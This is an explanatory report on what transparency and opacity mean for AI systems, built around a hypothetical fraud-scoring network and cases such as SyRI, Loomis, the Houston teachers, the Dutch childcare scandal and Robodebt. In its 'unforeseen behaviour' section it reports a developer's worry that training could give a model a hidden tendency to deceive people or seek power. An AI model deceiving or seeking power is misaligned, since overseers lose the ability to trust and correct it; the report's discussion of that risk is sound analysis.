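# What transparency means for AI systems, and which complaints about opacity each definition answers

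## What "transparent" and "opaque" mean when said of an AI system

Transparency in AI loosely means that people can know what they need to know about a system: that it is in use, what it does, how it works, why it gave a particular result, and who is responsible for it. Opacity is the lack of such knowledge. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count across 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. But people use the word to mean different things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven definitions, which range from telling consumers how a company stores their data to publishing enough detail for another laboratory to reproduce a result. Complaints about opacity vary just as much. They can refer to undisclosed use, secrecy, missing reasons, errors that people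 can't check for, a lack of anyone responsible, or unforeseen behaviour.

The word "transparent" comes from optics, where it describes a material that lets light through. Larsson and Heintz connect its appeal to an old metaphor in which knowing is seeing, and they point out that the metaphor makes transparency sound good before anyone has said what it is good for. The metaphor can also mislead about where the difficulty lies, because the developers of an AI system can usually look at every number inside it and may still be unable to say why it did what it did.

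### Models, training and weights

A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a question into an answer, or a claimant's file into a score. An AI system is a model together with the software, people and rules through which an organisation uses it.

In conventional programming, people write the rules, whereas in machine learning, developers choose the general form of the model, a learning procedure and a set of examples. For each example, the procedure compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces opacity to the fact that developers do not normally decide the final values of these numbers, and so do not wholly determine how the model solves its problem. This is also why the method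 is useful, because training can find solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

A neural network is a model built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after a small operation such as replacing negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights.

To illustrate legibility, suppose a benefits office scores claimants for fraud risk. A claimant gets 3 points for a late income report, 2 for having moved in the past year and 1 for being self-employed, and a score of 4 or more triggers a fraud investigation. Anyone who can add can work out from this rule that claimants are investigated only if they reported late and also moved, are self-employed, or both. Those are three of the eight possible combinations of the three facts. Claimants who report on time can score at most 3.

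The office also has a second version, a neural network trained until its outputs were identical. Every claimant gets the same score as before. A very small network can manage this. Write L, M and S for the three facts (late, moved, self-employed), each equal to 1 if true and 0 if not. Two inner units compute

h₁ = 2L + M + S

h₂ = L + S

and the output unit computes 2h₁ − h₂. Multiplied out, this is 3L + 2M + S, which is exactly the office's points. Yet the number 3 appears nowhere among the weights. Self-employment, worth one point overall, adds 2 to the score by way of one unit and takes 1 off by way of the other, so an inspector who looked only at the −1 might conclude that self-employment counts in a claimant's favour.

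A line of algebra is enough to make this network understandable, because it is tiny and its sums never fall below zero. Networks in real use have thousands to billions of weights, with cut-offs that operate only for some inputs, and no short calculation can simplify them in the same way. The office's own network is assumed to be of this larger kind. Zednik adds that the useful description of a network may not be at the level of weights. Many networks form internal representations of abstract features that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so a person could know every weight and still not know which features the network represents.

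The points rule also has a gap, since it shows that a late report loses 3 points but not why 3 is the right number.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Unreadable weights are only one cause of opacity. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three causes, and much of the later writing on opacity starts from her list.

One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy. Companies and public bodies keep training data, algorithms and test results secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, public authorities often cite the risk of gaming as a reason not to publish how their fraud-risk algorithms work. The benefits office might give the same reason for keeping its points secret. A claimant who learned them could conceal a change of address, but she could also start reporting her income on time, which is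 presumably what the office wants.

Another source of opacity is lack of technical skill. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes, in setting out Burrell's scheme, that reading code is a specialist ability. If the office published its points rule only as a computer program, a web developer would understand it easily, but a claimant who had never programmed would learn nothing from it.

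Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and complexity of learned models. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "cognitive mismatch", because the model's mathematics runs over a very large number of dimensions at once and human reasoning does not. Even if the office published all the weights of its network, neither the web developer nor a machine learning researcher could tell from them why the claimant scored 5. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the same point about experts in general, who may be able to understand a machine in principle but not in practice because it has too many weights and connections to go through.

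Listing the causes of opacity separately is useful because they have different remedies, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes from Burrell and applies to regulators. A disclosure law can end secrecy, but it doesn't help a reader who lacks the skill to understand what is disclosed, and a technical education does not make a billion weights readable. Several causes can also be present at once, so removing one may only reveal another. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* presents systems that can explain themselves as a fairly promising way to address both the skill problem and the scale problem, provided the explanations accurately describe what the model did.

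Opacity that comes from scale also includes more than one kind of ignorance. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity, which concerns the function that the trained model computes, from learning opacity, which concerns the process that produced it. Explaining why this claimant scored 5 would not explain why training settled on these weights when countless others would have given the same scores.

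### Boden, Muehlhauser and the effect of size

Openness as a political ideal is much older than computing. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) traces it to the Enlightenment idea that citizens should be able to scrutinise their rulers, and cites Sweden's 1766 law on public access to state information as an early landmark. In AI, the demand for transparency first had more to do with keeping control of machines. In 1977 the philosopher Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms but not to stop them. One of her safeguards was that "programs should be intelligible and explicit", with nothing important hidden in the code.

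In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser wrote the survey *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. It reports a common view among engineers that testing a system as a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but that people can check more if they can also inspect its insides. For some systems, they can then prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. Hand-written logical rules are at the transparent end of the spectrum, neural networks are near the opaque end, and decision trees are in between, closer to the rules. Unfortunately, the opaque methods also tended to be the powerful ones.

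Muehlhauser then questioned whether the whole ranking holds as systems grow, but did not settle the matter. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes. With 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, the comparison is much less clear. The Bayesian network may even be more transparent, because a user can at least query it for the probability it assigns to a given claim.

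The expert systems of the 1970s and after consisted of rules that people had written by hand. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) recounts that these rules grew so complex that users could no longer follow them and researchers had to invent ways of explaining them. The collection was illegible even though each rule was legible. So the benefits office's points rule is clear at least as much because it is short as because it is a rule. If it had four thousand lines of exceptions, it would lose most of its advantage over the network. Muehlhauser's most extreme case is a complete computer copy of a human brain, which would still be mostly a black box to its owners even though every bit was stored and searchable.

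### To whom, about what, for what purpose

Muehlhauser also left open how much of a system's transparency is intrinsic to it and how much depends on the interface used to inspect it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already proposed, in 2009, that opacity is never intrinsic. On his definition, which Zednik adopts, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things a person could cite to explain what the system does. Which elements count depends on who needs the explanation. In Zednik's example of a bank's loan-scoring system, a teller needs to know what kind of data to enter and which output to pass on, while an engineer needs to know the variables in between.

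Purpose matters as well as audience. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Crash investigators would want a full record of the car's decision-making. The driver only needs to know, quickly, that the car has not recognised the cyclist, and the full record would get in her way.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, turn this into a definition: a system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can provide answers to that person's legitimate questions, meaning those that arise from the person's rights, duties and responsibilities. They applied the definition to a recruitment tool before a municipality integrated the tool into its hiring. The tool interviews candidates by chat and returns a ranked list with scores. A diagram of the system shows that it does not use the candidate's CV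 in scoring, but the diagram does not show how it scores a free-text answer, which appears as a single step with no internal detail. The tool scores most candidates automatically and sends a minority to human evaluators, but the recruiter cannot tell from the output which route a given candidate took. The recruiter sees a score for each question, while the candidate sees only the total.

Their definition deliberately leaves out whether the person can understand the answer. They reason that an answer must exist before anyone can phrase it well. That is reasonable, but it also excludes lack of skill, one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, so the definition works best as a minimum requirement for transparency.

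So the question "Is the benefits score transparent?" has no answer until someone fills in the blanks. How they fill them also determines how much the switch from points to a network matters.

| To whom | About what | For what purpose | Does the switch to a network matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | That a score exists | To know there is something to contest | No. A letter does the job for either version. |
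| Claimant | Which facts brought her to 4 | To correct a wrong fact or appeal | Yes. The published points show it and published weights do not. |
| Auditor | Whether the self-employed face more investigations than others | To detect unfair treatment | No. The outputs are identical, so the pattern is too. |
| Engineer | Which step produced a wrong score | To repair it | Yes. The rule has three steps to check and the network has thousands of weights. |

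### Official definitions

Governments and standards bodies define transparency differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, writes in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that the term "carries multiple meanings". The first meaning it gives is disclosing that AI is in use. For the OECD, transparency also includes helping people understand how developers built and trained a system and how it operates, but it does not generally include sharing source code or datasets, which may be proprietary or too technical to help. The OECD defines explainability separately, as enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about.

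*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework now under revision, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, "regardless of whether they are even aware that they are doing so". NIST's definition therefore does not require telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, which is the OECD's leading element. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27*, which restates an expert group's non-binding principles, includes telling people this in transparency, along with explainability, traceability and the duty to inform affected persons of their rights.

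The international standards bodies give the broadest definition. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines transparency as the property of a system "that stakeholders receive relevant information" about it. The taxonomy's headings cover computing hardware, the origin of datasets, environmental effects and labour practices. A benefits office that told every claimant about its scoring system but kept the points secret would meet the OECD's first requirement but leave most of the ISO/IEC headings blank.

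### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

The meanings of related terms are also unsettled. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, with data scientists favouring the first and policymakers the second, and put both under transparency. Lipton's much-cited 2018 scheme instead treats transparency as a branch of interpretability. NIST distinguishes all three. In its account, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" and what the result means to the user. NIST therefore puts a model's mechanisms under explainability, whereas many machine learning researchers would put them under interpretability. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) mixed up these two terms, and notes added after publication correct the error and attribute it to an oversight.

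This confusion has practical consequences. For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), researchers spoke to people who build and deploy large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Most of them took the meaning of "transparency", "explainability" or "accountability" for granted and distinguished between the terms only when prompted. One argued that making a system transparent necessarily makes its outputs fair, but a transparent system can still be unfair, just as a rule can be discriminatory even when an office publishes it in full.

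It helps to define three terms separately. Transparency is the broad term, and always needs a stated audience, subject and purpose. Interpretability is understanding of how a model's internal parts produce its outputs. Explainability is whether somebody can give the person who receives a particular result a true and usable account of how it came about. A system can have one of these without another. The benefits office could publish every weight of its network without anyone understanding them. An engineer could work out what the weights do, and the office could forbid her to tell claimants. A caseworker who understands nothing of the network could rerun a claimant's file with one fact changed, and correctly tell her that her score would have been 2 instead of 5 if she had reported her income on time.

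## What critics object to when they call a system opaque

Two books for general readers did much to turn opacity into a public grievance. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale wrote about the firms that compile credit reports, rank search results and trade securities. His main objection is that these firms collect more and more detail about people's lives, while people learn very little about what the firms do with it. He attributes some of this ignorance to real secrecy, a barrier such as a password, and some to legal secrecy, such as a bank employee's duty not to reveal customers' balances. When secrecy fails, firms resort to obfuscation, for instance by answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale calls the result opacity and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility", which implies that somebody could always end it.

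Pasquale doesn't treat disclosure as enough on its own, since a firm can obfuscate by disclosing too much. He proposes "qualified transparency", in which regulators or auditors see information that the public can't.

Mathematician Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* uses its title for models that are opaque, work on a large scale and damage people's lives. Baseball models don't qualify, because anyone can look up the data and every new game is used to correct them. O'Neil's examples include the score that led the Washington, D.C., school district to fire Sarah Wysocki, a teacher, in 2011. Wysocki's principal and her pupils' parents thought highly of her, but a formula that compared her pupils' test results with their earlier ones rated her badly. She suspected that teachers at the pupils' previous schools had tampered with the earlier tests, which would have made her pupils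 seem to get worse, but the district stood by its decision.

Nobody could explain Wysocki's score to her, she could not check whether cheating had affected it, and no official would take responsibility for correcting it. Pasquale and O'Neil mostly discuss such objections together. This report divides them into six below, so that each can be compared with the definitions of transparency that might answer it. The division does not come from either writer or from any court.

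| Complaint | What people object to | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed use | They do not know that a system is in use | A claimant never learns that she has a fraud score |
| Secrecy | The owner knows how the system works and will not say | The office keeps its points to itself |
| Missing reasons | They get a result without grounds that they could contest | A letter announces an investigation and does not mention the late income report |
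| Uncheckable error | Outsiders cannot find out whether results are wrong or biased | Nobody outside can tell whether the office wrongly suspects the self-employed more often than others |
| Absent responsibility | Nobody answers for harm | The office blames its software supplier, and the supplier blames the office's data |
| Unforeseen behaviour | The makers themselves cannot foresee what the system will do | The engineers do not know how the network will score an unusual claimant |

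Secrecy and missing reasons are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. The office could publish its points without ever telling a claimant which ones she had collected, or keep the points secret and still tell her that her late report counted most.

### Undisclosed use: the Dutch SyRI system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link the files of tax, benefits, immigration and municipal authorities and pick out people to investigate for fraud. The law allowed it to draw on 17 categories of data. The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not be eligible. If the system flagged someone, the responsible minister could issue a risk report. The report stayed on a register for up to two years, and the police could request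 it.

The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or that a risk report about them existed. The government announced each project in its official gazette. A person could ask to see what the register held about her, but she would have to suspect something first.

The State withheld the risk model even from the judges. It told them that SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn from data, and the court said it could not check this. As the State described it, the model gave points for each risk indicator and flagged cases that reached a cut-off. The benefits office's points rule has the same form, so a layperson may well have been able to read SyRI in a few minutes.

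The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life, which in its view includes being reasonably able to keep track of one's own data. It ruled that the provisions on SyRI did not bind the organisations that had sued or the people they represent. It did not order the State to disclose the model, and the claimants got rid of the system without finding out how it worked.

### Secrecy: State v. Loomis

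Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates from one to ten how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

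Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the program as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors, so Loomis, the prosecution and the judges did not know. Loomis and the State even disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, and the State thought it only compared men with other men.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had produced it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). His report listed 21 questions and the answers used in the assessment, including his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have pointed to other evidence that the scores were mistaken. This answers only part of his objection. A benefits claimant in the same position could check whether she was correctly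 recorded as having reported her income late, and correct the record if not, but she could not learn that lateness took 3 points off her score, so she could not argue that it counted too heavily.

The court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, but they may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains the scores must carry written cautions, including that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high-risk. These cautions alert judges to the limits of what they know about a score but don't explain how it was calculated.

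Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called her court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

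### Missing reasons: the Houston teachers

A year after the Loomis ruling, a federal judge was stricter about a secret formula. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores grew compared with a statewide average. The software company SAS calculated these "value-added" scores with a method it kept secret from teachers and the district. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that nine teachers and their union sued in 2014.

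A public employer in the United States generally cannot dismiss a teacher during her contract without due process. The employer must tell her the cause in enough detail for her "to show any error that may exist". In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether teachers were told enough about their value-added scores to meet this standard. The district gave them a general description of the method, a guide to reading their results and a list of the pupils linked to them. It conceded that no teacher could reproduce her own score from this information. The union's expert, who had far more access to the computer code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either.

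The court compared the case with that of two air traffic controllers whose employer dismissed them over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough, and that the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves. Value-added scores are harder to check than urine samples because each score depends on comparisons with other teachers' pupils, so a mistake in one teacher's data could alter everyone's results. The district had told teachers it would not correct a single score, partly because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again. Small errors could also matter, because teachers scoring −1.99 and −2.01 fell into different categories, although the union's expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

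The court let the teachers proceed only with their claim that they could not find out whether the district's supplier had applied the formula correctly to them. The judge treated the quality of the formula as a separate question. The teachers had also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, but the judge dismissed that claim, holding that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The parties then settled. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added measures and paid $237,000 in legal costs.

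Loomis and the Houston teachers both invoked the constitutional right to due process against formulas that were equally secret. Their cases seem to have come out differently because of how much the score decided. The Wisconsin judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, while Houston's policy made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. This distinction relies heavily on judges being right about what influenced them.

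### Uncheckable error: COMPAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Outsiders can sometimes find errors in a system without seeing how it works. Journalists at ProPublica, whose analysis the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited, obtained COMPAS scores for about 10,000 defendants in a Florida county and compared them with what the defendants did next. They found that the scores wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this, but the two sides could argue about it without the formula because they had scores and outcomes to compare. Studies for state governments also disagreed about how accurate COMPAS was, and nobody had finished one for Wisconsin.

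The Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should examine. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this discriminatory. A foreign parent under investigation could not see the indicator or know that other foreign parents were being investigated more often. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who examined flagged applications did not know why the model had flagged them. The authority could find the problem because it had legal powers to inspect the tax administration's records. It later fined the administration €2.75 million.

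The SyRI judges had the same worry about bias. The government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. The court found that nobody could verify whether the safeguards against this were adequate, and it counted that against the legislation, though it did not find that the system had made such links.

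### Absent responsibility: who answered for the childcare benefits

The risk model explains why the Dutch tax administration looked at some families and not others, but not what happened afterwards to the families it looked at. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Many asked what they had done wrong and got no usable answer.

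A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It could not attribute the harm to one office. Parliament had passed a strict law, the tax administration had applied it without regard to individual circumstances, ministers had not kept parliament properly informed, and the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019, so each could blame another. The committee called on all of them to consider how to prevent a repetition and put the injustice right. The government offered affected parents €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021.

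If the tax administration had published its risk model in full, parents would have learned about the nationality indicator. They would still have faced the repayment rule, which was already public, and the courts that enforced it. Publication can help people hold an office responsible, but somebody with the power to judge the office has to act on what is published.

### Unforeseen behaviour: what the makers do not know

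In all these cases somebody knew, or could have found out, how the system worked. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that even the developers of large language models lack this knowledge. When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, they do not know precisely why it chooses some words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He considers this lack of understanding nearly unprecedented in the history of technology. He worries most that training might produce an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power, which developers could neither predict nor easily rule out by looking inside the model.

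Amodei, who heads a company that builds models and studies their insides, argues in his essay for that kind of research. Others see the same danger as a reason to pause or stop development. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, researchers and executives warned that not even the creators of the most powerful systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. They asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. In November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *Claims Journal* (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit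 Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

This complaint differs from the others in the remedy critics ask for. Loomis wanted Northpointe to reveal something the company knew. A developer that does not know how its model will behave has no such knowledge to reveal, and its ignorance may not count as opacity under Pasquale's definition, because nobody can yet remedy it. The developer can disclose how much it does not know, but this alone does not settle the dispute, because that ignorance may be a reason to stop or slow down and is also a reason to do more research.

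### The case for secrecy

Companies and governments have some good reasons for keeping systems secret, and the courts took them seriously. The most common is that a formula is valuable property, which competitors could copy if a company like SAS or Northpointe had to publish it. The Houston judge accepted that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business, but he added that SAS's trade secrets did not entitle the school district to violate its employees' rights. When a public body makes decisions of this importance with a secret formula that rules out due process, he wrote, the remedy is to abandon the policy and leave the trade secret intact. A company may therefore keep its method secret, but it may lose public customers by doing so.

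The Court of Justice of the EU has since allowed a middle course between full disclosure and none. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When the customer asked how the assessment had reached its result, the firm that made it cited trade secrets. The Court held that a firm in this position must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much of it the customer may see. This is close to Pasquale's qualified transparency, and it lets a third party test a company's claim to secrecy. The ruling also concerns the right to an explanation, a separate matter.

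Governments more often say that people would game the system. The Dutch State withheld SyRI's risk model because citizens could adjust their conduct to it. This argument is stronger for some indicators than for others. People cannot change their past arrests, and COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, according to Northpointe's own guide, so gaming would be a weak reason to hide most of what COMPAS measures. Some of what SyRI looked for is easier to disguise, such as two people living together but registering at different addresses. But the Dutch legislature had already published that example and several others when it debated the law. The Hague court left room for some secrecy. It objected that the law gave no insight into the model and had no other safeguards to make up for this.

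Privacy is the hardest defence to answer. The judge saw that a Houston teacher could not verify her score without the test results of her past and present pupils and of the pupils across Texas with whom SAS had compared them. Pupils have an obvious interest in keeping those results from strangers. Critics can reply that one examiner, bound to confidentiality, could check the scores on behalf of all the teachers. That seems right, provided the examiner gets everything the calculation requires. The union's expert had special access and still could not reproduce a single score. Houston neither verified the scores it bought from SAS nor paid a contractor to do so.

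### Robodebt: a simple formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the six complaints because its formula was easy to understand. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

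The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. For annual income A and reported income r, the suspected under-reporting in a fortnight was

A/26 − r

whenever this came out above zero. The department then invited the person to prove the inference wrong, and demanded repayment from those who did not.

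Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. His average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the formula counts $1,000 of unreported wages in each of those 13 fortnights, or $13,000 that he never earned. The inference is reliable only for people who earn the same amount each fortnight, and many people on benefits do not.

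The complaint about unforeseen behaviour therefore does not apply here. The formula did exactly what its designers had specified, and anyone who could do basic division could have predicted its mistakes. The errors could also be checked, and by the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful.

Secrecy was a large part of the problem, but officials mainly concealed legal advice. In 2014 lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with social security law. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing that proposal. It also found that in 2017 another official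 had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019.

The people who received the demands had a different complaint. The University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so recipients could not tell whether a debt was wrong. The man in the example could have refuted his debt quickly if the department had told him in the letter that it had spread his wages over the whole year.

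The technology contributed to the harm. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". A caseworker who saw that a man had stopped work in December might have questioned whether he earned wages in March. Automation also let the department send so many demands that such checks would have been expensive. But a more readable formula would not have answered this complaint, which is about removing people from the process.

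The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed remedies that follow the same pattern. Two of its 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. Under these, departments would tell people in plain language that they use automation, give them a clear path to review, and open business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The government would also consider a body that could audit such systems. Many of the other recommendations concern the conduct of officials. One would require departments to attach legal advice to proposals that need it, and another would legally require public servants to help the Ombudsman.

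Holding people responsible has been slow. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that victims received about $112 million under a first settlement and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in June 2026. Three months earlier, the anti-corruption commission had cleared four of the six people the royal commission had referred to it and found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors because their key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal court.

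## What surveys and citizens' juries find people want to know

The most detailed evidence on whether the public shares the critics' complaints comes from the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for AI, surveyed 3,513 adults in October and November 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They drew the sample from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random. They included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, whom surveys often miss, and weighted the answers to match the population.

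The researchers asked about eight uses of AI separately. For each use, people could pick any number of concerns from a list. Three of the concerns resemble critics' complaints about opacity.

| Use of AI | Hard to understand how it reaches decisions | Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | Unfair to some groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 54% | 52% | 14% |
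| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 54% | 48% | 16% |
| Predicting cancer risk from a scan | 41% | 50% | 21% |
| Facial recognition for policing | not offered | 45% | 15% |
| Driverless cars | 57% | 66% | 26% |
| Robotic care assistants | not offered | 50% | 26% |
| Large language models | not offered | 46% | 50% |
| Mental health chatbots | 44% | 46% | 12% |

The wording of the last concern varied. For welfare, it was that AI would be more likely than welfare officers to discriminate, and for language models it was that their training data would make them biased.

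Responsibility was on all eight lists, and about half of people picked it for most uses. More people worried about decisions being hard to understand when the AI assessed benefits or loans than when it read a cancer scan. This may be because someone who is refused a loan wants grounds to contest the refusal, while a patient mainly wants the scan read correctly.

Two other concerns about welfare were more common than either of these, at 60% each: that officers would rely too heavily on the technology, and that it would take less account of individual circumstances. Both resemble the royal commission's finding that Robodebt did harm by removing people from the process. An office could publish every detail of its scoring system without addressing either concern.

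The public seems much less worried about discrimination than the critics are. 14% thought AI would discriminate more than welfare officers do, while 39% thought it would discriminate less. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey of 30 countries, in which 54% trusted AI not to discriminate and 45% trusted other people not to. These results are weak evidence that the critics are wrong, because the people a biased system harms may be unable to see the bias, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. Low concern about discrimination may therefore partly be a result of opacity.

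### Telling people that AI is in use

Few people in the UK survey knew about the uses of AI most likely to affect their income. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan applicants and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. Most respondents therefore gave an opinion on welfare AI within minutes of learning that it existed. Their concern is real, but it can't have come from knowingly dealing with such a system.

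From the list of concerns about mental health chatbots, 63% of respondents chose the worry that people might not realise they were not talking to a human, second only to the loss of human contact. The researchers did not offer this option for any other use of AI.

Ipsos asked about disclosure more generally in a poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI by the Stanford University institute HAI, 79% agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose that use. Ipsos reports that 40% of all respondents agreed strongly.

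International polls rarely find more agreement than this, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing with such a statement. The statement also doesn't specify what a company would have to disclose, or when. A label on a photo app would satisfy it, and so would a letter telling a benefits claimant that she has a fraud score, though people may care far more about the letter.

### Appeals, laws and regulators

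The UK researchers also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, again letting them choose several answers. The most common choice was laws and regulation (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information on how AI systems had made decisions about them (61%). The first edition of the survey, Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), covered over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, and 62% chose laws and regulation. The two samples differ somewhat, so the rise is only indicative.

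Appeals and information are so close in these figures that their order matters little, and people need both. A claimant who can appeal but doesn't know why the office suspects her has little to base her appeal on. If she knows the reason but can't appeal, she can only hope the office reconsiders.

Support for regulators is higher still. In the 2025 survey, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators, and not only private companies, could stop the use of a harmful AI product. More than 75% called it "very important" that these bodies have a set of safety powers, including the power to obtain information about the safety of AI systems from developers. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers in later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

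American results vary more, partly because the questions differ. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The Stanford HAI report cites a survey of all 50 states in which 41% thought federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were not sure. It also cites an international poll in which 58% thought advancing science and medicine through AI was more important than regulating AI to protect industries it might affect, while 41% preferred regulation.

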